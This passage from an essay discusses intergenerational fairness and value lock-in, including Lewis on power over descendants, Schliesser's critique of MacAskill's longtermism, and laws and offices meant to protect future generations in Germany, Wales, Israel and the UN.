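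This is a fairer test than Jefferson's deadline, but it works best for money. Nobody knows how to weigh an inherited vaccine against an inherited degree of global warming, or how to value a form of government that people never had the chance to compare with another.

Madison also argued that people tacitly agree to laws they do not oppose. Otherwise, he pointed out, even majority rule would not bind anyone born after a society had adopted it. But silence is evidence of agreement only when people are free to object, and the people Jefferson and Madison enslaved were not.

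### Power over people who are not yet born

Tacit agreement would mean even less if one generation could choose what the next one wanted. C. S. Lewis, the British novelist and literary scholar, warned of this in *The Abolition of Man* (1943). He argued that what people call humanity's power over nature is really a power that some people have over others. For example, a passenger on an aeroplane has no power of her own to fly, because the airline can refuse to carry her, and someone else can use an aeroplane to bomb her house. Over longer periods, earlier generations have power over later ones.

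Later generations have usually been able to resist their elders' plans for them. Philosophers have drawn up elaborate plans for raising children, including John Locke's advice that they should wear leaky shoes, and Lewis was grateful to real mothers, nurses and children for ignoring these plans. But if one generation learned to make its descendants into whatever it liked, those descendants would be "weaker, not stronger", however wonderful their machines, because their ancestors would have decided how they would use those machines. Humanity's power would then belong mostly to that one generation, and within it to a few hundred people.

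Jefferson's heirs could at least resent an old law and try to change it, but people whose ancestors had designed them to love it would never try. Some mechanisms of lock-in, such as choosing the preferences of children and AI systems, would have this effect.

Lewis also argued that the designers would have only impulse to guide them, because they would see values as something to manufacture. This argument is less convincing, since a woman may know that she values honesty because her parents taught her to, and still have good reasons to raise honest children. The warning about power does not depend on this argument, because even kind and principled designers could deprive their descendants of the chance to disagree. But every upbringing shapes a child to some degree. Parents who teach a daughter to read and argue also influence her, in a way that makes it easier for her to reject everything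 else they taught her.

### Who gave longtermists the authority

MacAskill's 2022 book, *What We Owe the Future*, compares society to molten glass, which people can still shape but which may soon set. The political theorist Eric Schliesser reviewed the book in a series of posts on the academic blog Crooked Timber. In *On What We Owe the Future, Part 2 (some polemic)* (2022), he asks what gives MacAskill and his allies the authority to act as "philosophical legislators" for much of the future.

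Future people can't consent, and Schliesser adds in *On What We Owe the Future, part 6* (2023) that longtermists haven't obtained consent from the living either. MacAskill wants "open-minded" and "morally exploratory" values to guide the future, but many people have firm beliefs and no wish to explore. Schliesser thinks it is very bad for people to have to take part in something that violates their conscience. In *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* (2022), he notes that most of MacAskill's examples of long-lasting values resulted from conquest. On this view, people who fear a rigid future should work on institutions that prevent empires and keep cultures diverse.

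The best reply is that people who do nothing also shape the future. Governments that approve coal-fired power stations affect later generations without their consent, and so do people who have children. MacAskill's claim is also conditional. If some set of values will be locked in either way, he would prefer an open-minded set, but he thinks it would be even better to remove the risk of lock-in.

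This shows that influence without consent is unavoidable, but not that every form of it is acceptable. A philosopher who argues for a treaty leaves everyone free to disagree, and Schliesser accepts that MacAskill proposes nothing illegal. Imposing the treaty by force would require a much better justification, especially if nobody could undo it.

Schliesser's charge is therefore more serious against AI companies, which are acting as well as arguing. In *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, Lovely (2026) writes that "no one voted for this", referring to the attempt to build machines that replace people. Elected governments have allowed this attempt, which gives the companies some authority, but only from people who can vote in those countries.

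### Why a good future may need someone to aim at it

Longtermists could avoid some of this criticism by only trying to prevent disasters and leaving the rest to later generations. In *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) argues that this would leave out most of what is at stake. Suppose humanity has an 80 per cent chance of surviving this century, and a civilisation that survives will be 10 per cent as good as the best one people could feasibly achieve. The expected value is then 0.8 × 0.1, or 8 per cent of the best. Making survival certain would raise this by 2 percentage points, while making the surviving civilisation as good as feasible would raise it by 72 points, 36 times as much.

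MacAskill says these figures are close to his own views. The 10 per cent is low because he and his co-author Fin Moorhouse think even a rich and peaceful civilisation could miss a near-best future. They compare such a future to a small island, which a ship is unlikely to reach unless the crew steer for it. They suggest that the value of a future may be the product of many factors. If there are ten, including how people treat animals and digital minds, and civilisation gets each of them 80 per cent right, the future achieves only 0.8¹⁰, or about 11 per cent, of its possible value.

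If the ten factors were added instead of multiplied, the same civilisation would be 80 per cent as good as possible. People who think a free, healthy and peaceful world would already be close to the best will therefore reject most of the argument. MacAskill thinks the strongest objection is that nobody may know how to make a surviving civilisation much better.

He admitted in an interview with 80,000 Hours that he had "no clue what that good society looks like", and in *Better Futures* he calls it a great mistake to commit to one vision now. He wants people to aim for what he calls viatopia, a state from which society can guide itself to a near-best future, whatever that turns out to be. It would probably have a very low risk of catastrophe, many competing moral views and careful ways of making large decisions. But he leaves aside whether a great future also has to come about through a just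 process, which is largely what Schliesser's criticism is about.

### Four ways to bind or free later generations

People who want to treat later generations fairly can try to make decisions for them or leave them free to decide for themselves. The table compares four approaches.

| Approach | What it protects | How it can fail | Who has to enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fix an outcome, such as a permanent ban on slavery | People whom a later majority might harm | The outcome turns out to be a mistake | Courts or officials strong enough to resist a majority |
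| Fix only the procedure for changing the rules | Later people's ability to correct mistakes | A majority uses the procedure to abolish it, or nobody can ever get enough votes | Officials and soldiers who accept results they dislike |
| Give rules an expiry date | Later people's freedom from rules they did not choose | Good rules lapse, or legislators renew bad ones out of habit | Someone who can make those in power stop when their time is up |
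| Delay irreversible choices | Options that people might want later | A rival acts first, or the delay never ends | A body that can restrain every rival |

Germany has tried the first two. In 1933 its parliament used the procedure for amending the constitution to let Hitler's government make laws by itself, after the Nazis had arrested or intimidated many members. The 1949 constitution therefore bars any amendment to a few principles, including human dignity and democracy.

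Expiry dates have failed in both of the ways listed. In 1994 the US Congress banned many semi-automatic weapons for ten years, and the ban lapsed in 2004 although polls found most people supported it. Congress also set expiry dates for some of the surveillance powers it created after the attacks of September 2001, then repeatedly renewed those powers.

The most ambitious kind of delay is the long reflection, the centuries of moral inquiry that MacAskill wants before anyone does anything irreversible. It would begin only after people had reduced the risk of catastrophe to a very low level. He treats it as one possible form of viatopia. It would protect a great deal of option value, but only if nobody could break the agreement to wait. Hanson objected that any body strong enough to enforce the agreement could lock in its own values.

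One reader's comment on a forum summary of MacAskill's proposals, *How to make the future better*, suggests that without such a body, philosophical progress could easily go off course in a decentralised and competitive world. The participants in a long reflection would also change over the centuries, and whoever taught them or ran their AI advisers could influence their conclusions.

MacAskill's practical proposals are more modest and combine several of these approaches. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* recommends preventing anyone from using AGI to become a dictator, delaying decisions about who owns space, making new forms of global government explicitly temporary, and slowing the burst of progress that might follow once AI automates research. He also wants people to work on rights for AI systems, which would partly answer the objection that a human-centred future leaves out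 other minds.

*Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures*, a forum post, objects that signing space treaties now might prevent better ones that superintelligent AI could help write. A treaty that expired after 20 years could stop a rush to claim planets without binding anyone for longer. But if one country had become dominant by then, it would have little reason to sign another.

The case for fixing an outcome permanently is strongest when that outcome lets people change everything else. Enslaved people can't take part in revising the rules, and neither can the subjects of a dictator who has abolished elections. Bans on slavery and dictatorship therefore protect later people's freedom to choose as well as restricting it. A permanent rule for dividing the stars would be much harder to defend.

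### Laws and offices for future generations

People who have not been born can't enforce any of this. *What We Owe the Future* (2026), a blog post with the same title as MacAskill's book, points out that courts usually require an identifiable person who has suffered a definite injury, and future people meet neither condition. The philosopher Derek Parfit found a further problem. If a government uses up a country's resources, its policy will change which people are born. The people who are poor as a result in 200 years would not have existed under a better policy, so it is hard to say the policy made them worse off. Parfit thought the policy was still wrong, because the people born under it will have worse lives than other people could have had in their place.

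Some courts have made an exception. In 1993 the Supreme Court of the Philippines let a group of children sue the government on behalf of themselves and future generations over logging. The ruling influenced environmental law in other countries, but it only allowed the case to go ahead and did not cancel any logging licences.

Wales has gone further than most countries. Its Well-being of Future Generations Act (2015) requires public bodies to consider the long-term effects of their decisions. It also created a commissioner who can investigate and advise these bodies but can't overrule them. In 2019 the Welsh government dropped plans for a motorway around Newport that the commissioner had opposed. The first minister cited the road's cost and environmental damage, so it is hard to tell how much the Act influenced the decision. The same year, a judge considered the Act's duties too general for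 campaigners to use against a school closure. Wales's auditor general concluded in 2025 that the Act had made a difference but had not changed the whole system of government as its supporters had intended.

Offices with more power have not lasted. In 2001, Israel's parliament appointed a commissioner for future generations who could in effect delay bills by demanding time to examine them. When his term ended in 2006, parliament did not replace him, partly because some members thought he interfered too much. Hungary elected a commissioner in 2008 with wide powers to investigate environmental harm, but in 2012 it made the post a deputy's job in the general ombudsman's office. An office meant to restrain legislators depends on their continued support as long as they can close it.

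In September 2024 the members of the United Nations adopted a Declaration on Future Generations, promising to take the interests of future people into account. The declaration is not legally binding, but the members agreed to review their progress at the General Assembly session that begins in September 2028.
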